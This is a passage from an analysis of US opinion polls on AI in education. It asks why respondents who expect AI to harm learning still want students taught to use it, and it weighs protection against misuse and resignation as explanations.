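The wording of the questions could explain part of the difference. Quinnipiac's March question covered all of education, so many people probably thought of young children, while the April question was about college students. A parent could want phones and chatbots kept out of third grade and still want a college senior to know how to use AI. But New America's respondents were mostly negative about AI even when asked about college students, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

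Respondents were also forecasting AI's overall effect in March, but judging what students need in April. People can expect AI to do more harm than good and, for that reason, want students to learn how to use it.

The polls best support a simpler explanation, that people distinguish between knowing how to use AI and having AI do the work of learning. In the Change Research poll, 63% supported using AI to understand a topic and 85% opposed using it to write assignments, so at least 48% held both positions. In the April survey, at least 26% wanted students to learn to use AI but opposed AI tutors. Malloy made the same distinction, saying that Americans want students to know how to use AI but that "it's a different story about its application". People who hear "AI in education" may think first of chatbots writing essays, which would lead them to expect harm without objecting to lessons in using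 AI well.

One possible reason they want the lessons is to protect students, who may come to less harm if they know what mistakes chatbots make and when getting help becomes cheating. Parents' worry about cheating fits this explanation, as does the word "responsible" in the Child Trends question. But the April survey left that word out, and teaching AI use still had wide support.

People may also be resigned to AI, disliking what it does to education but expecting students to need it at work anyway. In August 2025, Carnegie's *Summer Research Series* (2025), a study of how families use AI when choosing a college, reported that parents in particular saw AI as inevitable and in need of careful planning. Carnegie sells marketing services to colleges, so the finding is better as an illustration than as a measure of public opinion. Workers show a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 survey,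 53% of white-collar workers expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while 55% were learning new skills to use AI at work. The two groups must overlap, but the overlap could be as small as 8% of these workers.

No existing poll included a question about why people wanted AI taught, so the polls can't show whether the main reason is protection against misuse or resignation to AI. Comparing groups gives only weak clues, which don't favor either explanation. If protection were the main reason, the people most worried about misuse should be the most supportive of lessons. But in the April survey, adults aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to think students use AI to avoid learning and the least likely to call teaching AI important. Their answers don't fit resignation either, because that age group includes most of Gen Z, the generation most pessimistic about jobs. In March, 81% of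 Gen Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Patterns across age groups can reverse among individuals, though. Within each age group, the people who worry about misuse may be the ones who most want AI taught. Quinnipiac asked the same 1,210 people both questions in April, so it could check this by comparing how the "avoid learning" and "help them learn" groups answered the question about teaching. To find out whether resignation explains support for teaching AI, it would have to ask a new question, such as whether people would still want colleges to teach AI if employers did not require it.
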